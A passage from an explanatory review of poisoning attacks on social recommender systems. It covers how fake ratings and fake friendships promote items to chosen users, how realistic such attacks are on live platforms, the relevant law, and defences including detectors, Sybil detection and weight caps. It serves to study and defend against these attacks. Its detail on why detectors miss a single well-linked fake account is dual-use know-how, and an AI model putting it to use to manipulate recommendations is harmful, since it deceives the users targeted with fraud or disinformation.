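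| social regularization | pulls Ana, half as strongly as a mutual link |
| SocialMF | pulls Ana, more weakly the more people the account trusts |
| SoRec, TrustSVD | none on Ana, but some on the people who trust her |

The model that Hu and colleagues attacked allows only mutual friendships, so their attacker needs the target user to accept a friend request. Yu and colleagues' result suggests that the attacker doesn't need this acceptance on sites where anyone can follow or trust anyone else.

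### Sellers who compete

Yeh and colleagues studied sellers who attack the same recommender, one after another. The recommender learns from ratings, a social network and a graph of related items.

They treat the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then chooses the best reply. The leader plans for that reply. If *x* is the leader's fake data, *y* the follower's, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the losses they want to minimize, the leader solves

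$$\min_x F_1\big(x,\,y^*(x)\big),\qquad y^*(x)=\arg\min_y F_2(x,y).$$

Both losses depend on the trained recommender, so the problem has three levels, with training at the bottom. To see how a small change in *x* affects the outcome, the leader needs

$$\frac{dF_1}{dx}=\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial x}+\Big(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial y}.$$

An attacker who ignores a rival uses only the direct effect, $\partial F_1/\partial x$. The gradient's other term accounts for how the rival will change her own fake data in response. Yeh and colleagues get the gradients from a differentiable substitute for the recommender.

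This can change the plan. Suppose the new film trails a rival film by 0.5 points for both Ana and Ben, whose lists each have room for one film. The producer can raise his film's score by 0.7 for both, or by 1.4 for Ana alone. The rival seller can then raise her film's score by 0.4 for both, or by 0.8 for one of them.

| Producer's plan | Lists before the reply | Lists after the best reply |
|---|---|---|
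| 0.7 for both | 2 | 0 |
| 1.4 for Ana | 1 | 1 |

He should concentrate his effort if he has a rival and spread it otherwise. Concentrating it keeps Ana's list safe, because his film then leads by 0.9 and the rival can add at most 0.8.

In experiments with public datasets and one opponent, the method beat all the earlier attacks that Yeh and colleagues examined, by up to 10.6 per cent in the promoted item's average predicted rating and up to 11.4 per cent in its hit rate for lists of three. If these are relative gains, the largest would raise an average rating from 3.0 to about 3.3, or a hit rate from 0.20 to about 0.22. The gains reflect better planning across the whole attack, so they provide little evidence about friendships in particular. The planner also has to know, or guess well, the rival's goals and resources.

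### How links act in a graph neural network

Many newer recommenders use graph neural networks. These treat users and items as points in a network and compute each point's vector from those of its neighbours, then from their neighbours, and so on. LightGCN, a simple version, repeats one step:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sum_{w\in N(v)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\,h_w^{(k-1)} .$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of *v*'s neighbours and $d_v$ is the number of neighbours. The model adds up the vectors from all the steps to get the final vector.

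This gives fake ratings a way to affect Ana's vector, which they mostly lack in matrix factorization. Suppose Ana and a fake account have each rated four films, and they share one film that 25 people have rated. The fake account's vector reaches Ana in two steps, with a weight of 1/√(4 × 25) × 1/√(25 × 4) = 0.01. If the model applied the same formula to friendships, and both had four friends, a direct link would carry the vector in one step with a weight of 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25. So an attack on user vectors in a graph model does not need social links, but a link can have a much stronger effect than a popular film.

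### An attack without access to the model

*Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* describes MultiAttack, an attack meant to make recommendations worse for everybody. The attacker does not know the model or what other users have rated, but can see the friendship network and each item's popularity, which many sites publish. The attacker also controls 50 "spy" accounts and can read their recommendation lists.

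A preliminary test added ten fake accounts to a graph-based recommender and compared three kinds of fake links: random links, links within a community, and links between communities. The researchers used an algorithm to divide users into communities with many internal links. On data from the music site Last.fm and the review site Ciao, links between communities reduced accuracy the most. People in a community tend to have similar tastes, so a link between communities mixes signals that the model would otherwise keep separate. On Ciao, links within a community improved the recommendations, but this result needs replication because ten accounts are a small addition to its 7,375 users.

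The full attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. Two agents pick users from different communities to befriend, and a third picks items from the least popular tenth of the catalog. After adding every two fake accounts, the attacker reads the spy accounts' recommendation lists. The reward is the share of unpopular items on those lists, a stand-in for poor recommendations because the attacker cannot measure accuracy directly.

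The table shows accuracy as NDCG for lists of ten, a measure that gives more credit for relevant items nearer the top. The number of fake accounts was 2 per cent of the number of genuine users on Last.fm and Ciao, and 0.5 per cent on Epinions.

| Attack | Last.fm | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.124 | 0.195 |
| random links, random items | 0.147 | 0.122 | 0.168 |
| learned links across communities, random items | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.181 |
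| MultiAttack | 0.118 | 0.106 | 0.154 |

On Last.fm and Ciao, replacing random links with learned ones accounted for about half of the total loss in accuracy. On Epinions, learned links made the attack weaker than random ones did. Links across communities are therefore not always more effective than random links, at least when the items are chosen at random. Every attack in the comparison included some fake links, so the results don't show how much an attack gains from having them at all.

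These figures also come from tests in which the fake accounts joined the network after the model was trained. They changed the vectors the model computed, but not the model itself. In separate tests, the recommender was retrained on the fake data, which is poisoning in the usual sense, and the losses were smaller. Against SocialLGN, a version of LightGCN that also uses friendships, MultiAttack cut NDCG by 4 per cent on Last.fm and 9 per cent on Ciao, compared with 24 and 14 per cent in the first tests. The two sets of tests used different models, so retraining may not be the only reason for the difference.

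The effect is weaker still on SBPR, the model closest to matrix factorization. SBPR is an older social recommender that learns user and item factors from rankings. On Last.fm, MultiAttack lowered SBPR's NDCG from 0.200 to 0.194, but a cruder attack, which links to users with many friends, raised it to 0.206. The 0.006 drop could be mostly noise, since an attack meant to do harm raised accuracy by the same amount.

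### From degrading to promoting

MultiAttack's experiments did not track the rank of any single item, so they don't show that a producer promoting a film should befriend people in different communities. An attack can make accuracy collapse without helping any particular film. It can also get a film onto three chosen users' lists with no visible change in accuracy. A link within a community could even improve recommendations overall while still promoting the film to that community's members, but the experiments did not test this.

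They do show that recommendation lists alone can guide the choice of fake links. The reward resembles one for promotion, because it rises when unpopular items enter the lists. But on Ciao the least popular tenth contains about 10,000 items, and some of them will nearly always appear. A single obscure item gives far less feedback. If it started with a hit ratio of 0.0015, like the average promoted item on Yelp in the influence-function study, it would appear only 0.075 times on average across all 50 spy lists. Almost every early attempt would earn a reward of zero, so the program would have little to learn from.

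### Reaching chosen users without fake links

Researchers have attacked chosen groups in graph-based recommenders, but with fake interactions such as ratings or clicks. One such attack, AutoAttack (Guo, Bai and Deng, 2023), models its fake users on the target users and learns which items to connect them to. Li, Jin and colleagues tested it in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025), on four datasets with 10 per cent fake users and 20 promoted items. AutoAttack got promoted items into the top ten for 81 to 87 per cent of target users. An attack with twice as many fake users, generated at random, reached 19 to 27 per cent.

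These rates look much higher than the 14 per cent that Hu and colleagues reported for a circle of friends, but they had only one fake account and one film, whereas AutoAttack had many accounts and 20 chances to reach each list. AutoAttack also caused much more disruption than a precise attack should, reducing the recommender's hit rate for items that users really liked by 26 to 31 per cent. Some loss is unavoidable, since promoted items take up places on the target users' lists.

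Li, Jin and colleagues proposed a different attack that needs only one fake user and reached at least 99 per cent of the target users. It is a backdoor attack: the attacker builds a hidden weakness into the model during training and exploits it later. The attacker trains the recommender together with a small network that generates the fake user's vector. Connecting this user to the promoted items later raises the items' scores for the target users.

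They estimate that the attack reduces the recommender's accuracy by around 5 per cent. Their hit rates fell by two to three percentage points, which is 4 to 6 per cent of the original value on three datasets but 15 per cent on the Amazon data. The more important limitation is that the attacker takes part in training, and so has more power than a white-box attacker, who can only add data. The 99 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary fake account could do. One of the datasets, from the check-in service Gowalla, includes friendships, but the attack did not use them.

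### Recent work

Promotion attacks from 2025 and 2026 have mostly continued in this direction. *AlignPoison* (2026) describes a black-box attack on generative recommenders, which produce a recommendation step by step, as a language model produces text. The attacker adds only interaction histories, which train the model to associate the promoted item with a popular one and recommend it to people who have interacted with the popular item. *IndirectAD* similarly links the promoted item to another item, but assumes that the attacker has part of the site's data. The attacker trains a substitute model, tries one round of optimization with each candidate for the linked item, and picks the one that reduces the attack's loss most. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) adds fake reviews, written by language-model agents, to fake ratings.

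Researchers still use fake friendships to test how well social recommenders cope with unreliable links. In *Invariance Matters* (2025), adding fake relations to the network reduced the accuracy of every model tested, and adding more reduced it further. *PULSE* (2026) reports tests that replaced 5, 10 and 20 per cent of genuine links with random ones on book and business-review data. The fake links in these tests are noise and aren't designed to promote an item or reach particular users. The tests show that newer social recommenders still respond to false links, but they don't show how far an attacker could direct that response.

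The table compares the attacks by aim, fake data and knowledge.

| Attack | Aim | Fake data | What the attacker has to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2019 | promote an item to chosen users | ratings and mutual links | the algorithm and all the data |
| Yu and colleagues, 2017 | distort recommendations | ratings and links, including one-way links | a pattern fixed in advance |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | promote or demote items | ratings and triangles of links | a pattern for arranging links |
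| Yeh and colleagues, 2023 | promote an item despite a rival's reply | entries in a system with ratings, friendships and an item graph | a substitute model and a forecast of the rival's reply |
| MultiAttack | make recommendations worse for everyone | interactions and links | friendships, item popularity and 50 accounts' lists |
| AutoAttack, 2023 | promote items to a chosen group | interactions | a model of the target users |
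| Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025 | promote items to a chosen group | one fake user | control over training |
| *IndirectAD*, 2025 | promote an item | interactions | part of the data and a substitute model |
| *AlignPoison*, 2026 | promote an item to people who chose a popular one | interactions | public popularity and the system's outputs |

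## How realistic is the attack on a working platform?

All the experiments described so far used stored datasets, where adding a fake friend only means changing a zero to a one. On a working platform, the producer would have to know what the site computes, read his targets' ratings and friendships, get them to accept a fake account as a friend, and keep that account from being removed before the site retrains its model. The site would also have to use friendships roughly as the model does. Each condition is plausible on some platform, but the published studies do not identify a large one that meets them all.

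### Knowing the algorithm and the data

Platforms rarely reveal more about their recommenders than the general type of model. In *Reverse Attack* (2021), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested how much an outsider can work out from recommendations alone. They collected recommendations from four live services, trained a surrogate model on them, and checked how many of the surrogate's top suggestions for an item also appeared among the service's own.

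For lists of ten, the overlap was 97 per cent for Airbnb listings in Manhattan, 80 per cent for books on Amazon and 74 per cent for Amazon as a whole. It fell to 50 per cent for lists of twenty across all of Amazon, where the sample covered only 0.014 per cent of the items. An outsider can therefore learn a lot about which items a site treats as similar, which helps with the item route. But the surrogate contains no friendships, so an attacker cannot use it to estimate β or to find out whether links affect the site's predictions.

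Hu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can collect everyone's ratings and friendships. This is reasonable for a review site where members publish both, but much less so for a service that learns from what people click or watch, because outsiders cannot see those records. Without Ana's row of the table, the producer cannot calculate the similarity weight between her and a fake account.

Attacking a group requires less information than attacking one user. Shams and Leith assume only that the attacker knows a cluster's average rating of each item, and they argue that public ratings on sites such as Amazon and Goodreads are enough to estimate it. *IndirectAD* relies on companies such as Amazon and Steam having released parts of their data for research. Such data can show what a type of customer likes, but an anonymized release does not identify which row is Ana's.

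### Getting a friendship accepted

Shams and Leith object that the attack on social recommenders assumes fake users can quickly befriend real ones. Hu and colleagues do limit the number of links per account, but every link the algorithm chooses within that limit succeeds.

Field experiments on Facebook in the early 2010s give a rough idea of how often real people accept friend requests from fake accounts. About a fifth of randomly chosen users did, and later experiments reached particular people chosen in advance. Users' habits and platforms' defences have both changed since.

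At that rate, the group experiment on FilmTrust would have been hard to carry out. The fake account had up to about 14 links to members of a circle of friends. If it had asked everyone in the circle, about 13 of the 66 people in the larger circle would have accepted, and about 10 of the 51 in the smaller one. The attacker also couldn't have chosen who accepted, whereas the algorithm picks the most useful links.

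On sites with one-way links, the attacker can link to a user without that user's approval, but the link directly affects that user only in some models.

### Keeping the account alive until retraining

A fake account does not affect a trained factorization model until the site next updates the model. The attack fails if the operator removes the account and its data before that update. If the operator removes them later, the effect should disappear once the site retrains the model from scratch.

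In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) measured how long fake accounts last. They bought likes, comments and other engagement on seven platforms in late 2025, identified about 30,000 accounts that delivered it, and checked five weeks later which still existed. On average, the platforms had removed 50.4 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the 2024 round. The rate was highest on VKontakte (96 per cent) and lowest on TikTok (4 per cent), with X at 82 per cent, Facebook at 39 per cent and Instagram at 22 per cent. These accounts delivered engagement in bulk, so the figures may not apply to an account that rates films.

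Deleting an account does not always delete its activity. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the accounts' engagement stayed online. If a recommender also kept deleted accounts' ratings in its training data, the fake ratings would still affect item factors.

In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) said it acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9 per cent of them before any user reported them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that this total excludes blocked attempts to sign up, and that the company often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation.

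The 99.9 per cent figure describes how Meta found the accounts it acted on and does not measure the share of all fake accounts it caught. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5 per cent of Facebook's daily active people in the same quarter, up from 4 per cent in the previous one.

New accounts are also cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) found that the phone verification needed to open one cost an average of $0.08 to $0.12 on Meta, X, TikTok and Amazon. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which the company believes someone was storing for later use.

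For an attack with a few chosen targets, friendships are probably harder to get than fake accounts. Suppose each of the producer's three targets has a one in five chance of accepting his friend request, and his one fake account has a 61 per cent chance of surviving, the rate on Facebook in the five-week test. If these events are independent, he has a 30 per cent chance of having at least one link when the site retrains, but only a 0.5 per cent chance of having all three. A link that survives may still be too weak to change a recommendation list.

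### Does the site use friendships this way?

The assumption that a platform uses social regularization has the least public evidence behind it. Hu and colleagues mention Netflix, Spotify, Amazon and YouTube, but only as users of recommender systems in general. In 2018, Fang and colleagues linked Netflix to matrix factorization, YouTube to rules about which videos people watch together, and eBay to graphs of users and items. None of these descriptions involves friendships.

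A platform can also use friendships largely outside the model. It might show Ana what her friends have recently watched without changing her user factor. A fake friend could then bring the new film to her attention directly, without the producer having to optimize any ratings. On another site, a second model might re-rank the factorization's top candidates using other information, which could undo the effect of a small gain in the predicted score. We can therefore infer little about a particular platform from results for social regularization without knowing how it uses friendships.

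### Is a powerful attacker the right one to study?

Security researchers routinely study attackers who know more than real ones probably do. Algorithms leak and employees take their knowledge to new jobs, and an operator who relies on secrecy has no protection once the secret is out. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one with the same aims and resources. On this view, the white-box setting in the founding study is a sensible starting point, even if no real attacker is fully informed.

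Shams and Leith object that optimized attacks require "a rather powerful adversary" and often do little better than simple ones. They point to earlier experiments in which fake profiles based on average ratings did almost as well as the optimized attack. If that holds generally, research on elaborate attacks may lead defenders to focus on the wrong threat.

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge can matter more than this. In offline tests, they attacked a standard matrix factorization model with three methods that require different amounts of information:

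| Attack | What the attacker knows | Hit ratio, MovieLens, 1% / 5% fake users | Hit ratio, Amazon music, 1% / 5% fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| rate popular items and the promoted ones | item popularity | 1.5% / 12.4% | 1.3% / 20.0% |
| plan on the surrogate model | recommendations only | 2.6% / 25.4% | 4.3% / 35.9% |
| Li and colleagues' gradient attack (2016) | the algorithm and all the data | 4.8% / 30.6% | 7.6% / 46.4% |

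With 1 per cent fake users, the fully informed attack did three to six times as well as the simple one. The surrogate attack fell in between, so an outsider could gain part of the advantage without inside knowledge.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In one of the experiments that Shams and Leith cite, the attack was optimized for a graph-based recommender and then used against matrix factorization. Optimization should help less when it targets the wrong system, so it is most useful to the well-informed attacker whom Shams and Leith consider unrealistic. The FilmTrust experiments cannot show whether the same holds for fake links, because they had no simple attack as a baseline.

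### Attacks designed to be more practical

Recent studies have tried to reduce what the attacker needs, but none of those described here adds fake friendships. Zhang and colleagues included the follower networks of Twitter and Google+ among their datasets, but the recommender in those tests suggested accounts to follow rather than using follower links to help recommend items.

*IndirectAD* focuses on the number of fake accounts an attack needs. Many earlier attacks needed about 1 per cent of the user base, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. *IndirectAD* tested 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. On Amazon book data, its promoted item entered the top twenty for 1.14 per cent of users at the higher level and 0.38 per cent at the lower, while the closest comparable attack reached no users at either level. These effects are small, but 0.38 per cent of a million users would be 3,800 people.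 The study also tried some simple statistical detectors, but did not test the whole attack against a working platform's defences, such as registration checks and fraud detection.

The share of fake users is a poor measure of the effort a targeted attack takes. In social regularization, a fake friend's influence on Eva depends on her ratings and her other friends, not on how many strangers use the site. One fake account was 0.06 per cent of the users on FilmTrust and would be 0.0001 per cent on a platform with a million, but its link would affect her equally if the item factors were the same. The effort required by the user route therefore grows with the number of target users rather than the size of the platform. A large platform protects Eva only if it is better at finding fake accounts or if its users are harder to befriend.

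Language models could make such attacks easier to run. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent coordinates a group of fake users and changes their behaviour each round according to how the recommender responds. The system outperformed earlier attacks in offline tests with the same number of fake users. However, the agent tracks the promoted item's average rank, and a site that shows only ten items would not reveal that item's rank when it falls outside the list.

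There is little sign of such systems in use so far. In August 2026, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale", although AI-generated content had become nearly standard in many of the operations it tracks. Meta expects defenders' current advantage to be temporary.

### Who could be harmed, and who would notice?

An unwanted film in three users' recommendations is a nuisance, but the same technique could do more damage if it promoted a fraudulent investment, a useless treatment or political disinformation to people likely to fall for it. Shams and Leith mention predatory targeting of communities on social media as one reason to study such attacks. Meta reports that influence operations already use AI-generated personas to address diasporas in their own languages. Those operations rely on posts and conversations, but they show that some attackers want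 to reach a particular community.

Fake friendships suit this aim because close communities are often densely connected. A recommendation could also seem more credible if several friends received it at once, since each might conclude from the others' lists that the item is popular.

Users outside the targeted group see nothing unusual to report. If an attack reaches 50 of a platform's million users and the operator checks the lists of 1,000 users chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes none of the 50 is about 95 per cent. Even if it includes one, a single odd film on that person's list looks like an ordinary mistake. Shams and Leith likewise argue that attacks on clusters raise less suspicion because their effect is limited to one group.

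### Are there documented cases?

None of the sources described here documents an attack on a working platform that used both fake ratings and fake friendships to promote an item to chosen users. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because they would be hard to notice and a platform that found one might not disclose it.

In the closest demonstration on live services, described by Fang and colleagues, Xing and co-authors showed that outsiders could manipulate personalized results on YouTube, Amazon and Google search by planting false activity in a user's own history. That attack can target individuals precisely, but it changes the victim's record instead of adding other accounts, and Fang and colleagues considered it hard to carry out on a large scale.

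Fake reviews and fake followers are much better documented than poisoning attacks, but they usually work by persuading people who read the praise or see a high follower count. A poisoning attack changes the data the recommender is trained on, so it can succeed even if nobody ever looks at the fake account. A fake five-star rating can both impress shoppers and enter the training data, so some ordinary review fraud probably shifts recommendations as a side effect, but that would not make it a targeted attack.

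Buying advertisements is also a simpler way to reach a chosen audience. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought 206,234 advertising views for €130, using fake accounts to place the advertisements. A recommendation does not look like advertising, but the producer would have to value that highly to choose months of uncertain work with fake friends.

### What the law covers

Consumer law in the US, the EU and the UK prohibits much of what the producer would do. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, bars businesses from creating or buying reviews by people who do not exist, and counts a star rating without text as a review. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false reviews and endorsements that promote products. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites that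 publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones.

These rules apply less clearly to fake friendships. The US rule also bans buying fake followers to misrepresent one's influence for commercial purposes, but the producer wants his fake friend to change the recommender's calculation, not to make him look influential. The UK has also acted against the supply of fake accounts. In April 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, it became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that suppliers use to verify fake accounts in bulk. The law had not yet taken effect that December.

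Rules on platform risk are broader but aim at larger harms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year, including risks from their recommender systems and from inauthentic use of their services. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to consider how their algorithms expose users to illegal content. Neither law would be likely to cover an attack that shows a lawful film to 50 people, but they might cover one that spreads investment fraud.

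Such assessments also depend heavily on what a platform can detect. LinkedIn has rated the remaining risks most relevant to disinformation as "Low" or "Minimal". Social Media Today (2026) reports that the company's detections of inauthentic activity in the EU rose by 46 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rise could reflect more fake activity, better detection or both, and the count excludes any small attacks that went undetected.

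## Which defences work when fake ratings come with fake links?

Most published defences look for patterns that many fake accounts share, so they work best against attacks with dozens of accounts, but the producer may need only one. Few tests include fake links, and the clearest of these used links between the fake accounts and random users rather than a chosen group.

The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* divides defences into filtering out false data before training and making training more robust. An operator can also watch a trained model for sudden changes, or combine many models so that a few fake accounts provably cannot change certain results.

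### Detectors that use ratings and links

Xu and Zhang (2019), in *Detecting shilling attacks in social recommender systems based on time series analysis*, track how each item's ratings are distributed over time and forecast the next period by exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent periods more weight. They flag items whose ratings depart from the forecast, which narrows the search to a set of suspicious users. A classifier then separates fake from genuine accounts using four features that combine ratings and trust links. On data from CiaoDVD and Epinions, the method improved precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) while still finding most of the fake accounts.

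The forecast works best against large attacks. Suppose a film usually gets 20 ratings a week, 8 of them top ratings. Thirty fake top ratings would raise the share from 40 to 76 per cent, but one would raise it only to 43 per cent, well within normal variation. A fake account that never rates the promoted film does not appear in that film's ratings, although its links can still change the target users' factors.

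Zhang and colleagues, who simulated hybrid attacks on FilmTrust, built a detector called DMD that joins the ratings and the trust network into one graph. DMD takes random walks through the graph, for example from a user to a film to another user who rated it, and gives each user a vector that reflects who appears nearby on these walks. It passes this vector and the user's factor from matrix factorization to a classifier trained on accounts already labelled fake or genuine.

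DMD found 93 per cent of the roughly 150 fake accounts in the main FilmTrust test, with a precision of 0.92. Its F-measure, which combines the two figures, was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the best rival. Across other attack sizes and rating patterns, the F-measure ranged from 0.86 to 0.97. It showed no clear trend as the number of fake links grew, so the ratings may have provided most of the evidence.

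All the fake links in these tests went to random users. DMD might be worse at detecting attacks that choose their links deliberately. When a walk follows a trust link, it is more likely to move to people who share many neighbours with the current user. A fake account shares few neighbours with the random people it links to. If it linked to many members of one circle of friends instead, it would share neighbours with all of them, as a genuine member would.

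### Detecting fakes from the shape of the network

Sybil detection looks for fake accounts in the friendship network and can ignore ratings altogether. One common method gives some trust to accounts known to be genuine and lets it spread for a few steps, with each account passing its trust to its friends in equal shares. The method then divides each account's trust by its number of friends. If $T_i$ is the trust of account *i* and $d_i$ its number of friends, the score after one more step is

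$$\frac{T_i^{\text{new}}}{d_i}=\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{f\in F_i}\frac{T_f}{d_f},$$

which is the average of its friends' previous scores.

The method works against large groups of fake accounts that mostly befriend one another. If a fake account has 49 fake friends with a score of 0 and one genuine friend with a score of 1, its new score is 0.02. But a single fake account whose friends are all genuine, each with a score of 1, gets a score of 1. The method assumes that fake accounts have few links to genuine people, and a successful link attack on a circle of friends breaks that assumption.

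### Well-concealed attacks and language models

In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues designed STOP, a detector for small attacks that imitate genuine ratings. It connects users who have rated enough of the same items, removes weak connections, and learns a boundary around normal behaviour. In tests on MovieLens, FilmTrust and Douban data, STOP usually found every fake account and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of genuine users or fewer. Its lowest detection rate in the main tests was 71 per cent, for one attack with six fake accounts on FilmTrust.

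Feng and colleagues then looked for the point at which STOP fails. With only three fake accounts on Douban, STOP classified every user as genuine in four of the six attacks whose size the researchers could vary.

They argue that such small attacks cannot do substantial damage, because the recommender's average hit rate barely changed. In one attack with six undetected accounts, the rate fell from 0.788 to 0.777. This conclusion may hold for attacks on the whole system, but not for targeted attacks, which barely affect the average hit rate.

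*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) presents a graph neural network for detecting fake accounts run by language models, which can write fluent reviews and give ratings that fit an invented personality. The network combines the connections between users, items and reviews with the text of the reviews and the times at which an account posts. Its average F-measure on these accounts was 0.825, compared with 0.716 for the best detector based on text alone. Removing the timing information lowered the score more than removing either the text or the specialised graph model.

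The published error rates do not fit those scores, however. At an attack size of 1 per cent, TH-GNN reportedly found 89.6 per cent of fake accounts, wrongly flagged 4.1 per cent of genuine users and had an F-measure of 0.872. On a site with 10,000 genuine users and 100 fake ones, it would then flag about 90 fake accounts and 410 genuine ones, which gives an F-measure of 0.30. The three published figures are consistent only if about one account in five in the test data was fake. The ranking of the detectors may still be right, but on a site where 1 per cent of accounts are fake, most flagged accounts would probably be genuine.

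### Why one account is hard to find

These detectors rely heavily on repetition, such as many accounts rating the same item, posting at the same time or befriending one another, and a single account provides none of this. If the account has only one rating, TH-GNN has no gaps between posts to record, and STOP cannot link the account to others if it requires them to have several items in common.

| Detector or attack | Smallest number of fake accounts | Fake links |
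|---|---|---|
| DMD | about 75, on FilmTrust | random |
| STOP | 3, on Douban | none |
| TH-GNN | about 30, on MovieLens | none |
| FilmTrust attack by Hu and colleagues | 1 | chosen to reach the target users |

False alarms are also a bigger problem when fake accounts are rare. In its main FilmTrust test, DMD wrongly flagged about 12 genuine users while finding 141 fake ones. At the same error rates, it would still flag about 12 genuine users if there were only one fake account. A site could ask all 13 or so flagged users to verify their identity, but with a million users, the same false-alarm rate would mean about 8,000 checks.

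A lone fake account can still be easy to spot. The attack on circles of friends gave one account about 14 links and a single rating, on a network where people had 1.6 friends on average, so even a simple rule could detect it. The attack on individual users, with one link and up to about 40 ratings, would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary behaviour.

### Watching for sudden changes in the factors

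An operator can also look at how new data changes the model, rather than judging accounts. Shams and Leith propose a check on item factors. In their simulation, an item's factor moved less as genuine ratings arrived and had largely settled after about 100. They then measured how much each new block of 20 ratings changed the factor's distance from a reference point, the average factor of one cluster of users. Blocks of fake ratings changed this distance much more than genuine ones did. The operator would discard a suspicious block before retraining.

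The check is less reliable for new or obscure items, which have few genuine ratings. The average item in the Yelp data used to test the influence-function attack had only 20, so its factor might still be changing without any attack. Shams and Leith also note that attacks with fewer than 1 per cent fake users do not change the item factor significantly, and the single account used on FilmTrust was only 0.06 per cent of users.

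A fake link can change Ana's score for the new film without changing the film's factor. This cannot happen in the recommender Shams and Leith studied, which had no friendships. They also suggest updating item factors less often than user factors to slow the spread of an attack, but this could backfire in a social recommender. It would delay the effect of fake ratings, while fake links would still take effect each time the site updated the user factors.

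The training formula suggests a matching check on user factors, which Shams and Leith did not propose or test. For each new friendship, the site could calculate how far the link moves the user's factor. With all other factors fixed, the change caused by account *s* is

$$\Delta u_k=2\beta\,g_{ks}\,M_k^{-1}\,(u_s-u_k^{0}),$$

where $u_k^{0}$ is user *k*'s factor without the link and $M_k$ is the matrix from the condition for her factor with the link included. In Eva's example, this gives 0.68 for her second component, which is the full effect of the attack. With ten factors, each calculation needs only a ten-by-ten matrix, so a site could run it for every new link.

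A large change would not prove an attack, because a genuine friend with unusual tastes could have the same ratings as the fake account and would then move Eva's factor by the same amount. The check would be more useful if the site also counted how many people's lists a film enters because of one account's links. A film that reaches seven members of a circle through one new account deserves a closer look. If an attack targets only one person, the site could see what changed but could not tell whether an attack caused it.

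### Removing doubtful links

Researchers on social recommendation also distrust links because many genuine friends have different tastes. *Graph Bottlenecked Social Recommendation* (2024) distinguishes unreliable links from links between people whose preferences have little in common, and tries to remove both. It looks for the smallest part of the social network that still carries the information needed for good recommendations. *Robust Preference-Guided Denoising for Graph based Social Recommendation* (2023) uses people's ratings or other feedback to decide which links to keep, and improved recommendations on three public datasets.

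There are no reliable labels for bad links, so these methods have to infer which links are bad. *Invariance Matters* avoids this by training the model under many patterns of noise and favouring preferences that stay stable across them. This may work well for random noise, but possibly less well for fake links aimed at a particular person, which aren't random.

Similar taste is also a poor test of whether a friend is real. In Eva's example, a rule that removed every link with a weight below 0.5 would stop only one of the four possible fake accounts, the one with a weight of zero, which had no effect anyway. The rule would keep both accounts that got the film onto her list and remove genuine friends whose taste differs from hers.

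The published tests do not settle how well more sophisticated methods would do. *Denoised Self-Augmented Learning for Social Recommendation* (2023) reports good accuracy after the researchers added 10 to 30 per cent fake connections, but these were random connections between users and items rather than fake friendships, and they did not promote any particular item.

### Limiting the pull of each friend

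An operator could also keep every link but cap its similarity weight. The formula for a user's factor shows which users this would harm. The table shows Eva's predicted score for *t* when she is linked to an account that has given A a 4, B a 5 and *t* a 5. It uses the strengths that Ma and colleagues used for Epinions and keeps the other factors fixed.

| Highest weight allowed | Eva has rated only A | Eva has also given B a 1 |
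|---|---|---|
| no cap | 4.15 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 1.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| no link | 0 | 1.00 |

When Eva has rated only A, the cap protects her from a fake account, but it has the same effect on a genuine friend with the same ratings. If Eva would really give *t* a 4.5, a cap of 0.1 increases the prediction error from 0.35 to 2.00, and a cap of 0.02 increases it to 3.67. When she has rated B, the cap changes almost nothing, because her own rating already determines the result. The cap therefore reduces accuracy mainly for users with few ratings, whom social recommendation is supposed to help.

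A cap works better when it affects the fake account more than genuine friends. Suppose Eva has rated only A and has five genuine friends, each with a weight of 0.1 and a second component of 1. Her score for *t* is 0.83 without the fake account and 2.71 with it, because the fake account's weight is 0.49. A cap of 0.1 lowers the score under attack to 1.43, removing about two thirds of the attack's effect. When there is no attack, the cap doesn't change her score, because none of her genuine friends' weights exceeds it.

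Real friendships vary more than this, so any cap would weaken some useful ones. Average accuracy might still fall only slightly, since the weights made little difference to it on Douban. On FilmTrust, where social regularization made predictions worse for users with few ratings, a cap might even help those users. An operator would have to measure accuracy separately for users with few ratings, because the overall average might not show a loss among them.

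### Giving suspicious accounts less influence

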